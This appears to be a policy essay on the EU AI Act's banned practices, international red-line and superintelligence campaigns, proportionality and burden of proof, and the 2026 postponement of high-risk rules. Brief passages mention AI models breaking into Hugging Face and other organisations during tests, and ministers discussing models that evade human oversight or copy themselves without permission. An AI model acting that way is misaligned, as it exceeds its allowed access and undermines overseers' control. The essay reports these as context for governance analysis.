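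The provider of a general image generator can avoid the bans with reasonable safeguards. It might remove sexual material from the training data, train the model to refuse requests or filter its output. These measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A generator with good filters can therefore stay on the market even if a determined user occasionally defeats them, as long as the provider responds. For general-purpose products, the prohibition amounts to a duty to reduce risk, backed by the fine for a banned practice. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) asked legislators in April to limit the ban to systems without adequate safeguards and to avoid harming open-source development.

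AlgorithmWatch also signed EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine civil society groups. The groups object that legislators rushed the new bans through the wrong process instead of using the annual review. The review would have allowed more time to gather evidence, but the Commission would still have had to propose a law afterwards. The groups also point out that European companies can still export systems that are illegal to use at home. That weakens the claim that some practices are simply unacceptable, since the harm to a person abroad is the same.

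### Uses, but not capabilities or training

Legislators describe the banned practices as "particularly harmful and abusive" and contrary to EU values and fundamental rights. In most entries on the list, somebody uses AI against people who could in principle be identified, such as a worker whose employer infers her emotions from her face or a woman whose photograph a stranger alters to make her look naked. The entries on manipulation and exploitation depend on significant harm, which could be physical or financial. The others mainly protect privacy, dignity and equality.

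No entry forbids a level of capability or a kind of training. A capability ban might forbid releasing a model that could shut down a power grid without human help, whatever its maker intended, and a training ban might forbid letting a model improve itself without human approval. The 2026 prohibitions come closest, because a regulator can consider a system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities" when deciding whether abusive images are a foreseeable result. Even so, legislators left providers free to develop the capability itself.

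The EU's legal powers partly explain this pattern. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, most of the bans rest on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, and three restrictions on police use rest on its power to protect personal data. A market law naturally begins to apply when somebody offers a product. But the EU used the same market power for its directive on animal experiments, which controls what scientists do in laboratories. Leaving out AI research was therefore a political choice, which legislators could reverse.

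### Can a recall do the work of a ban?

Authorities can also remove individual products from the market. If an AI system breaks the Act's rules, a national regulator can order its provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If a high-risk system meets every requirement but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, regulators must require the company to take measures so that it "no longer presents that risk". If no such measure exists, the company could comply only by taking the system off the market.

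The Commission can use its similar powers over general-purpose models when this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses to withdraw a model risks a fine, but a smaller one than for a prohibited practice. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fines would be:

ignoring a request to withdraw a model: 3% × €20 billion = €600 million

engaging in a prohibited practice: 7% × €20 billion = €1.4 billion

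These powers can produce the same result as a ban for one product, and they are more flexible because officials can act on dangers that legislators did not foresee. But under a ban, every company knows in advance what it may not do. A withdrawal applies only to one company, after officials have built a case, so a competitor could still release a similar model. The provider can also offer safeguards, which the Commission may make binding before closing the case. If the developer has published the model for download, a recall cannot retrieve the copies people already have.

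Withdrawal works well when a product proves unexpectedly dangerous, but it is a poor substitute for a ban on building a certain kind of system. The Commission could come closer to such a ban by publishing the conditions under which it would always demand withdrawal, because developers would then know the limit before they spent money on training.

### Prohibitions in international texts

The G7's Hiroshima Code, unlike the EU's bans, covers development as well as use, though each developer decides which risks are unacceptable. It rules out systems that endanger safety, security or human rights, undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or promote criminal misuse. But the G7 listed one of the most alarming possibilities, models that copy themselves or train other models, as a risk to test for rather than as something not to build.

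The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI requires each government that joins to assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or other measures for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that makes this assessment and bans nothing has complied. Still, the treaty puts the words "moratorium" and "ban" into binding international law on AI, and campaigners can ask a government to show that it made the assessment. The treaty largely exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use.

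In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. It says that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. This is a firmer position than the G7 or the Council of Europe took, but UNESCO cannot enforce it, and governments disagree about what counts as mass surveillance.

### The call for red lines

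The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* starts from what nobody should do, instead of ranking all uses of AI. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it on 22 September 2025 as the UN General Assembly met. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms". They define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances.

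The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported that more than 200 prominent people had signed at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. More than 300 have now signed, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, signed as an organisation.

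The campaign leaves the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats and endorses none in particular, but it gives examples. Some concern uses, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, and they overlap with the EU's list on social scoring and child abuse material. Others concern what a system can do. Governments might forbid the deployment of AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction. They might also forbid the development of systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, or that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them. These bans on development would apply to systems still in the laboratory, which the AI Act does not cover.

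These lines have conditions too. A ban on self-improvement "without explicit human authorization" allows it with authorisation, much as the EU allows live facial recognition with a judge's approval. The campaign also builds on risk-based rules, citing as precedents the EU's top tier, the Seoul commitments and OpenAI's promise to halt development of models with critical cyber abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. A red line like OpenAI's is a risk threshold, because the developer may cross it once it is satisfied with its own precautions. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical, after judging its safeguards sufficient.

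To prevent this, the organisers propose a treaty, national licensing and an independent body to inspect companies. They point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The convention shows that rival states can accept a ban and inspections. But AI would be harder to inspect than a stockpile that can be weighed, because a model may acquire a dangerous ability that its own developer has not noticed.

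Governments have talked to the campaign but have not given it the agreement it wants. The organisers say they have had contact with diplomats from over twenty countries and held six workshops, whose attendees included representatives of the EU, the UK, Brazil, India and Japan. They say the same six dangers, including weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, emerged independently at each workshop, although they convened the workshops themselves. They also list leaders who have supported binding international guardrails, including Pope Francis, who died five months before the launch.

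Two days after the campaign's launch, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. He was not replying to the campaign, but the treaty it wants, with its own inspectors, would be hard to reconcile with that position. The United States and China can still accept a specific limit, as Presidents Biden and Xi showed in 2024 when they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

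### The Statement on Superintelligence

A month later, on 22 October 2025, a second campaign, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, made a simpler demand. It would forbid anyone to develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports the project. This reverses the starting point of the AI Act, which lets people build a system unless legislators have forbidden it.

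The more than 71,000 signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports an accompanying poll in which 64% of Americans said that developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current, unregulated development of AI. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but this does not follow from the poll, because some of the other 95% may want a race with rules or have no opinion.

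The statement defines its default more clearly than its limit. In the introduction, the institute describes superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but in its press release it says "most". A system could meet the press release's definition years before it met the introduction's. The institute also didn't say who would decide whether scientists agreed or the public approved.

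Supporters also read the request differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, takes it to forbid actions with a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence about. He thought any reasonable version would barely affect AI development for the next few years. No government has enacted the prohibition. On this reading, its effect would depend on someone recognising the dangerous training run before it began.

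| Text | What it rules out | Does it cover development? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Listed practices | No | EU legislators |
| Hiroshima Code | Advanced systems with unacceptable risks | Yes | Each developer |
| Council of Europe treaty | Uses that a government finds incompatible with its values | Mostly not | Each government |
| UNESCO recommendation | Social scoring and mass surveillance | No | Each government |
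| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Lines still to be negotiated | In some examples | Governments, by treaty |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Superintelligence | Yes | Not specified |

### Does the top tier help or hinder new bans?

One objection to risk tiers is that they make a ban look like an exception. Once legislators have put a short list of banned practices in the top tier, people may assume that everything else is acceptable if the required paperwork is done. The 2026 law offers some support for this objection. Its drafters defended the new prohibitions as "justified interferences" with free expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and stressed that they were "closely tailored", but nobody has to write a comparable defence for leaving a practice off the list.

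The list's history supports the opposite view. It doubled while legislators negotiated the Act and grew again within two years of the Act's entry into force. After the Grok scandal, campaigners had an existing article to amend, with penalties already attached and a yearly review where they could raise the subject again, so they did not have to persuade anyone that the EU could ban a kind of AI. The need for new legislation slows additions, but it also protects existing bans, because the Commission cannot delete one on its own.

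All these additions concerned uses that already had visible victims. They show that legislators can add bans of that kind to the top tier, but they are weak evidence that legislators could ban something before it had harmed anyone. To ban a kind of training, legislators would have to amend the research exemption as well as the list, and campaigners would have no scandal to cite unless the disaster had already begun.

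A ban on releasing certain capabilities would be easier to fit into a risk-based system, and it could follow the rule on intimate images. Legislators could forbid the release of any system whose capabilities make serious help with a biological weapon a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless reliable safeguards prevent it. A company could still build the model, but regulators and courts would judge the safeguards instead of the developer alone, and the company could be fined up to 7% of turnover.

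## Do proportionality clauses favour permission?

Most international texts on AI apply the principle of proportionality in some form. In the EU, for example, a company could ask the Court of Justice to annul a ban on dangerous capabilities as disproportionate. Proportionality clauses favour permission when experts dispute how likely a harm is and the regulator has to prove it. The effect is much weaker when the possible harm is very large, or when the developer has to show that its system is safe enough.

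### A test for public power

German judges developed the modern proportionality test to restrain the state. In 1958 the Federal Constitutional Court held that a Bavarian law violated an applicant's freedom to choose an occupation by letting officials refuse to license a new pharmacy if the area already had enough. German courts now ask whether a measure helps to achieve its aim (suitability), whether a milder measure would work as well (necessity), and whether the burden is out of proportion to the benefit (balancing).

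EU judges use a similar test. In *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), drug makers and distributors challenged a ban on fattening livestock with certain hormones. The Court of Justice held that a ban on an economic activity must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim. If several measures would achieve the aim, legislators must choose "the least onerous", and its disadvantages must also not be disproportionate to the aim.

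If the EU forbade companies to release any model that could design a pathogen, a court would ask whether the ban made an attack less likely. It would then ask whether something milder, such as filters or access only for vetted biologists, would protect people equally well. Finally, it would compare the losses to companies and researchers with the protection gained. A decision to let companies release the model would not face these questions, because it restricts nobody.

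In practice, judges give EU legislators wide discretion. According to *Proportionality in EU Law* (2017), they usually strike down an EU measure only if it is manifestly disproportionate, but require national governments to use the least restrictive means. Wolters Kluwer's *Proportionality stricto sensu and the need for an autonomous EU rule-of-law review* quotes the standard for the balancing step, under which a measure fails only if its disadvantages to some businesses are "wholly disproportionate" to its advantages. An encyclopedia entry, *Principle of Proportionality*, reports criticism that the court neglects this step and so protects individual rights too little. The entry cites a 1994 judgment on banana imports, in which the court asked only whether the measure was "manifestly inappropriate".

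This leniency would help the EU defend a ban on a kind of AI. The court upheld the hormone ban even though scientists disputed the danger, and it accepted that some traders might lose a lot of money. A single member state would find it harder to defend a restriction on an AI service from elsewhere in the EU, because it would need to support its case with evidence.

### "Graduated and differentiated" measures

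The proportionality clause in the Council of Europe's treaty on AI covers the measures governments take. In the text that the Council of Europe sent to its parliamentary assembly, these measures must be "graduated and differentiated" according to the "severity and probability" of harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The clause can require more of governments as well as less, because they must do more about greater dangers.

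The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), which accompanies the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation of it, leaves the balancing to each government. Governments may take account of their "national agenda for artificial intelligence", rely on existing laws, or use non-binding guidance. They may also adjust duties to what companies can manage, and their assessments can include the benefits society expects from a system. On the side of caution, governments should consider how long a harm would last and whether anyone could reverse it, which a calculation based only on probability and severity can miss.

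The guidance sets more conditions for banning a use of AI than for leaving it legal. A government should consider a ban or moratorium only if it finds that a use poses an unacceptable risk, and it may first examine whether other measures could reduce that risk. It should also review the ban, and may lift it once the risk has fallen, though the review can also find new practices that are unacceptable. The only comparable condition for leaving a use legal is the duty to assess whether a ban is needed.

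An early draft of the treaty also applied proportionality to the use of AI. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces a clause from 2022 that required public authorities to consider the "necessity and proportionality" of a system before using it. A city that wanted software to select families for welfare checks would first have had to consider whether it needed the software. Negotiators weakened the clause in early 2023 and removed it by July. They also removed a scheme of risk levels that included bans. The July draft, the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights* (2023), kept the clause on graduated measures under the heading "Risk-based approach". The negotiations were confidential, so outsiders cannot say why the drafters made these changes.

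Stoyanova does not think the missing risk levels make the treaty weaker than the AI Act, because the Act's high-risk category has ambiguous exceptions. That is a fair point, but losing the clause on public authorities matters more for the burden of justification. That clause would have required an authority to justify using AI, whereas under the final text governments are to fit their restrictions to the risk. Under UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, people who choose to use AI should still justify the choice as proportionate to a legitimate aim.

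No state had ratified the treaty when Stoyanova wrote. Within the EU it may change little, because the European Commission (2025) proposed to implement it exclusively through the AI Act.

| Text | Key words | What depends on the risk | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe treaty | "graduated and differentiated" | Government measures | Each government |
| AI Act, preamble | "intensity and scope of the risks" | The type and content of the rules | EU legislators |
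| AI Act, Article 9 | "judged to be acceptable" | Whether a provider has done enough | The provider, at first |
| Hiroshima Code | "in line with a risk-based approach" | Developers' precautions | Each developer |
| Seoul commitments | "unless adequately mitigated" | Whether a company may continue | Each company |

Ebers describes the rule behind the AI Act's tiers as "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules". The table shows that this rule can govern quite different decisions.

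### How much risk may remain?

Article 9 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's current edition, applies the idea to individual high-risk systems. The residual risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole, so a provider cannot offset a serious danger against several small ones. Before sale, the provider must test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" it has defined in advance. The Act does not set these thresholds, so a maker of recruitment software might decide, for example, that its system may wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants. The Act also calls for an "appropriate balance" when providers combine the safeguards it requires.

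Legislators disagreed about how far providers should go to reduce risk. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argue that the 2021 proposal's standard of "as far as possible" is unworkable because a provider can always add another safeguard and needs to know where to stop.

Their evidence comes from medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers consider costs when deciding how far to reduce risk. The standards body then clarified that manufacturers could not take economic considerations into account in Europe. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew where risk reduction should end. Some consultants told manufacturers who still wanted to weigh costs that they "should create a separate document for that purpose". Companies still compared costs with safety under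 the strict wording, but they now had a reason to hide the comparison from inspectors.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a standard of reasonableness like the one courts use in negligence cases. What is reasonable depends on how likely and how severe a harm would be, what a precaution costs, and how much the precaution would reduce the usefulness of the activity. They give the example of speed limits. Cars limited to five kilometres an hour would kill fewer people but be of little use.

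Proportionality clauses could easily become an excuse for doing less, so one proposal is to use a version that gives more weight to safety. Under the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) standard, a company may omit a safeguard only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In some industries, the greater the risk, the larger the disproportion has to be. Those who propose this approach for AI consider it well suited because some of AI's dangers are improbable but extremely serious.

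The final Act uses the standard "as far as technically feasible" and follows neither the Parliament nor the Council completely. Legislators did not adopt the Parliament's proposals that providers should "reasonably" judge the remaining risk acceptable and weigh precautions against a system's benefits. They also dropped the Council's proposal to consider only the risks "most likely to occur", which would have excluded most disasters from the assessment.

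*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, by Fabian Teichmann, reads ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") into the final text anyway. On this reading, providers may stop once further safeguards would be grossly disproportionate, but the standard rises as technology improves. If engineers find a way to remove a bias, a provider can no longer call that bias acceptable. The article also equates "as far as possible" with ALARP, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's insistence, for medical devices, that the two were different.

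Teichmann suggests that a provider might argue that a risk nobody can yet remove is as low as current technology allows, and therefore acceptable until a solution appears. This argument is more troubling for restraint, but elsewhere in the article he says that a provider should not deploy a system if the best available safeguards leave an unacceptable risk. The second position fits Article 9 better, because the Act requires providers both to reduce risk as far as technically feasible and to ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino agree that a system can remain too dangerous for its benefits even after its maker has done everything possible.

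### Who has to prove the probability?

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A safeguard costs 10 units and would certainly prevent an accident that does 1,000 units of harm. A regulator who simply compares average costs would require the safeguard if:

probability × 1,000 > 10

At a probability of 0.1%, the expected harm is 1 unit, so the safeguard's burden of 10 units is ten times the harm it prevents and looks excessive. At 10%, the expected harm is 100 units and the same burden looks small by comparison. The burden equals the expected harm at a probability of 1%.

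Suppose that the company's experts put the probability at 0.1%, the regulator's experts put it at 10%, and no test can settle the matter. With the same evidence and the same formula, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the regulator must prove that the probability is above 1%, it fails, and the company can do without the safeguard. If the company must prove that the probability is below 1%, it fails and has to pay for the safeguard.

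The size of the harm determines whether this matters:

| Harm | Break-even probability | Expected harm at 0.1% | Expected harm at 10% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 0.05 | 5 | Too expensive on either estimate |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1 | 100 | Depends on who must prove the probability |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 10,000 | Worth buying on either estimate |

The last row supports the defenders of proportionality. If the harm is large enough, even the company's own estimate justifies the safeguard, so nobody needs to argue about the burden of proof.

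However, catastrophic risks differ from this row in ways that bring the argument back. Experts disagree far more about them. If the company's experts said that the probability was one in a million, the expected harm would be 100,000 × 0.000001 = 0.1 units, and the safeguard would look excessive again. Restraint also costs more than a filter. Suppose that the only effective safeguard is to give up the model, at a cost of 2,000 units. The break-even probability is then:

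2,000 ÷ 100,000 = 2%

That lies between the original estimates of 0.1% and 10%, so the burden of proof decides the outcome once more.

A standard of gross disproportion would reduce the problem. Suppose a company may omit the original safeguard against a harm of 1,000 units only if the safeguard costs more than ten times the expected harm. At the company's estimate of a 0.1% chance of harm, ten times the expected harm is 10 units. The safeguard costs no more than that, so the company must buy it whichever experts are right. If the estimates varied more widely, a factor of ten might not be enough.

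### Are the costs of caution easier to see?

Even a neutral proportionality test may favour permission, because the costs of a rule are often easier to estimate than its benefits. A company can usually estimate the staff, fees and months of delay a rule would involve. The people the rule would protect often cannot be identified, and most will never know that it helped them. When the Commission proposed the AI Act, it had an estimate of compliance costs but little good evidence of harm. Proportionality clauses also appear in texts that include commitments to support innovation, which gives companies another reason to point to the costs.

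EU legislators adopted the high-risk rules despite the shortage of evidence. Harms also become as visible as the costs of regulation when victims come forward, as the quick ban after the Grok scandal showed. The bias towards permission is therefore most plausible for harms that have not happened yet, including catastrophic ones. This argument rests on a few cases, since nobody has measured how often visible costs prevent a justified rule from being adopted.

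Whether a ban survives a legal challenge can depend on the evidence that judges demand. The EU's court accepted the hormone ban in 1990 despite the scientific dispute, but in 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges found that it violated trade rules because the EU had not based it on a risk assessment. A government that wanted to ban a kind of AI before it had harmed anyone could face a similar demand if a treaty with such a requirement applied to the ban.

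The burden of making the case is divided between developers and public authorities:

| Decision | Who must make the case | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a high-risk system in the EU | Provider | The remaining risk is acceptable |
| Avoiding the extra duties for a model above the computing threshold | Provider | The model poses no systemic risk |
| Releasing such a model under the Code of Practice | Provider | Systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin |
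| Adding a use to the EU's high-risk list | Commission | It is at least as risky as the uses already listed |
| Withdrawing a product from the EU market | Regulator | It breaks the rules or endangers people |
| Banning a use under the Council of Europe treaty | Government | The risk is unacceptable |

In the EU, developers therefore carry much of the burden of proof before release, and authorities carry most of it when they want to add a restriction or remove a product. This counts against the claim that proportionality always requires the regulator to prove its case. But how strict the burden is depends on who must be convinced, and for most high-risk systems the provider only has to convince itself before sale. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want the rules to resolve uncertainty in favour of precaution, and want regulators and affected people to help decide what is acceptable.

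Defenders of proportionality reply that the principle is symmetrical and demands severe measures against severe harm. They are right about the principle as a guide for legislators. A government that applied the Council of Europe's clause in good faith could not respond to a serious danger with only minor measures.

Proportionality is less symmetrical in court, where a company can challenge a rule for being too strict, but somebody who thinks the rule is too weak generally has to show that the state failed in a duty to protect people. Stoyanova explains that this can be hard, because a government that foresaw a harm and could have prevented it may still not have violated human rights law. Preventing the harm might have been unreasonable or might have conflicted with other important interests.

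Legislators can shift the burden of proof to developers without abandoning proportionality, as the EU did with its computing threshold. They could restrain releases in the same way, by presuming that a model with a specified dangerous capability is too risky to release unless its developer proves otherwise to an independent authority.

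## Why do declarations pair risk with innovation?

Making developers prove that a model is safe would delay some releases, and governments rarely say in public that they want that. Since 2023 they have usually promised in the same declaration to manage AI's risks and to speed up its use. This pairing may mean that governments put safety below growth and will choose growth when the two conflict. It may instead be a compromise needed to get many governments to sign, one that leaves existing duties intact. The EU's 2026 amendment to its AI Act is a better test of these readings than the summit declarations, because the Act already contained binding duties that legislators could weaken, while the declarations created none.

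### The declarations compared

| Text | Governments | On risk | On innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Possible "catastrophic" harm; developers should test their models | "Pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | A risk-based approach and cooperation on safety research | Innovation as a goal related to safety |
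| Paris, February 2025 | More than 60 countries | Safe and trustworthy AI, as one aim among several | Better conditions for innovation and wider access |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Secure and trustworthy AI, through voluntary initiatives | Growth, and benefits shared worldwide |
| G7 chair, October 2026 | A summary of talks | Loss of control and misuse; measures before release | Productivity, public services and science |
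| Paris call, November 2026 | 6 countries, plus companies and nonprofits | Common tests and independent evaluation | AI "widely available to all" |

None of these texts calls for delaying or forgoing a model. In Seoul, companies made the promise to stop, in their separate commitments. The G7 had gone further in its 2023 Hiroshima Code by telling developers not to build systems with unacceptable risks.

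The Bletchley signatories included both the United States and China, yet they were unusually frank about danger. The day after the leaders' declaration in Seoul, ministers from a larger group of countries discussed models that might evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission, and agreed to work on identifying thresholds for severe risk. China took part in Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement.

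In Paris, the French hosts widened the subject to jobs, culture and the environment, and the warning about catastrophe disappeared. According to ECFR's *Regulate or stagnate* (2025), the declaration's signatories included China, India, Japan and the EU's member states, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. The American government argued that too much regulation stifles innovation, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that it could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

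These refusals are some evidence against the idea that emphasizing innovation persuades states to sign. The hosts had given innovation a prominent place, but the United States still did not sign, and neither did Britain, which wanted more on security. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, but it gave up little because the text relied on voluntary initiatives. At the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios again rejected global governance, having earlier rejected international control of AI at the United Nations.

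### What the G7 added in 2026

France chaired the G7 in 2026, and the group's language on risk changed within five months. In a declaration on 29 May, the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) named design flaws, weak cybersecurity, and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and promised a "pro-innovation approach to addressing these risks". They did not name loss of control. Much of the declaration was about helping small firms use AI.

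CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reports that AI's energy impact was a key sticking point with the United States in the same negotiations. The ministers kept the subject in the final text but covered only energy consumption. This is direct evidence that governments narrow a text to keep a signatory, though the dispute was about energy rather than safety.

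At their June summit in Evian, G7 leaders gave AI one paragraph in their *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss "emerging opportunities and potential risks". The G7 Research Group (2026) notes that founders and chief executives of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attended a working session at the summit for the first time.

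By October, after AI models had broken into Hugging Face and other organisations during tests, the G7 was discussing loss of control. In *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, 春夏冬 (2026) describes the French chair's statement on an online meeting of digital ministers. The ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before release, and considered a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work, but did not decide to create it. 春夏冬 points out that they discussed managing frontier models across borders but did not discuss halting development, which Communist members of Japan's parliament had asked their government to seek.

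The ministers planned to build on existing voluntary work, such as companies' reports on how they apply the Hiroshima Code. Nineteen organisations reported in the first round, in April 2025, and 31 in the second, in October 2026. Wider participation makes companies easier to compare, but a company can still report a serious danger and go ahead.

### Six governments instead of sixty

If governments dilute declarations to win signatures, a smaller group should be able to agree on more. The Paris call of 9 November 2026 is a useful comparison. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with four civil society organisations and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

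They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format. They went further than the G7 ministers in May and the 60 governments in Paris by committing to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation.

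This supports the view that broad agreement weakens what governments promise, but it does not explain why they mention innovation. The six governments did not need to satisfy the United States or China, yet they described their ambition as laying "the necessary foundations for safe adoption" and called AI an unprecedented source of progress. They may have wanted to attract more signatories, since the call remains open, or to accommodate the companies alongside them, which sell AI. The simplest explanation is that these governments want AI to be more widely used as well as safer.

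### Paul's study of the European market

The European Commission combined similar aims when it designed the AI Act. Paul (2024), in *European artificial intelligence “trusted throughout the world”*, argues that the Commission used risk-based regulation to build a competitive European market. A hospital in Brazil, for example, might prefer a diagnostic program that met strict European rules. The rules would then help sell the product as well as protect the patient.

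Paul uses cultural political economy, which studies how ideas and economic interests shape each other, to explain why the Commission found the idea of risk so attractive. Paul finds two existing theories insufficient. One treats risk-based regulation as rational problem-solving, in which officials direct their effort to the greatest harms. The other treats it as a way for regulators to make their decisions look legitimate.

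Paul drew on interviews with experts and a qualitative analysis of a substantial sample of documents to reconstruct two processes. In "semiosis", the giving of meaning, officials described some AI as unacceptable, some as dangerous but controllable, and the rest as ordinary. In "structuration", they turned those descriptions into different legal treatment. An uncertain technology thus became a set of products that companies could sell under known conditions. Paul finds that banning some uses as conflicts of values, and promising tight control over high-risk ones, helped the Commission create a European trademark of "cutting-edge AI".

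This kind of evidence can show how officials understood and justified their choices, but not what they would have done without the economic motive. Still, in Lingevičius's interviews, two of the Commission's own advisers also linked the risk-based approach to competitiveness. The preamble to the AI Act's 2026 amendment puts the internal market, the uptake of trustworthy AI, a high level of protection and support for innovation in a single sentence. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the EU based the Act mainly on its power to regulate the internal market and so had to give it a market purpose.

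The duties can be genuine even if Paul's thesis is right, because a trademark for trustworthy products is worth little if buyers learn that nobody enforces the standards behind it. The commercial motive can therefore support strict rules, as long as companies gain more from trust than compliance costs them. By 2025, many in Brussels doubted that the gains exceeded the costs.

### How the EU postponed its high-risk rules

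In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a programme to strengthen competitiveness and reduce regulatory burdens, "while maintaining the highest standard in promoting its values". The result was Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

Sources disagree about when legislators adopted the regulation. A timeline by the European Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026, but the Official Journal dates Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, when it was signed. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. That was six days before the duties for listed high-risk uses would have started.

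The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in recruitment and education, will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Legislators gave three reasons: technical standards and other guidance were late, national authorities and the bodies that check products were not ready, and compliance was costing firms more than expected. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's two main standards organisations for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one, in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still unfinished. Without an official standard, a company must work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or human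 oversight means, and risks a fine if it guesses wrong.

These are good reasons for some delay. In explaining the new dates, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union argued that implementation costs had risen too much to justify keeping the original date, but they did not estimate the harm to people whom a faulty system might reject for a job or a university place in the meantime. Public bodies and standards organisations caused much of the delay, but those people will suffer some of the harm from it.

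The delay can also have effects after it officially ends. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. For example, if a company first sells a CV-screening program in November 2027, an employer who buys an identical copy in 2030 could receive a program that has never gone through the Act's conformity assessment. The original Act already included this kind of exemption, but the later date lets more systems qualify. Many providers will lose the exemption when they make a major update.

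### Which duties survived?

When it announced its final vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, the European Parliament said the changes would help companies while keeping the Act's "main provisions and risk-based approach". The amended articles, published by the European Parliament and Council of the European Union, are largely consistent with this, with some exceptions.

| Subject | What changed |
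|---|---|
| Core duties for high-risk systems | Kept, but postponed |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | The Commission may limit duties where product law protects people equally well |
| Machinery | Moves to its own safety law, which must adopt similar requirements by August 2028 |
| Staff training | Firms must support staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level |
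| Technical documents | Simplified form extended from small firms to somewhat larger ones |
| Systems exempt from the high-risk tier | Providers must still register them, with less information |
| Prohibited practices | New bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| Models with systemic risk | Main duties kept, and enforcement began on schedule in August 2026 |

The last row matters most for catastrophic risk because it shows that legislators did not postpone the rules on the most capable models. The amendment is therefore much better evidence of how the EU treats everyday harms under economic pressure than of how it treats weapons or loss of control.

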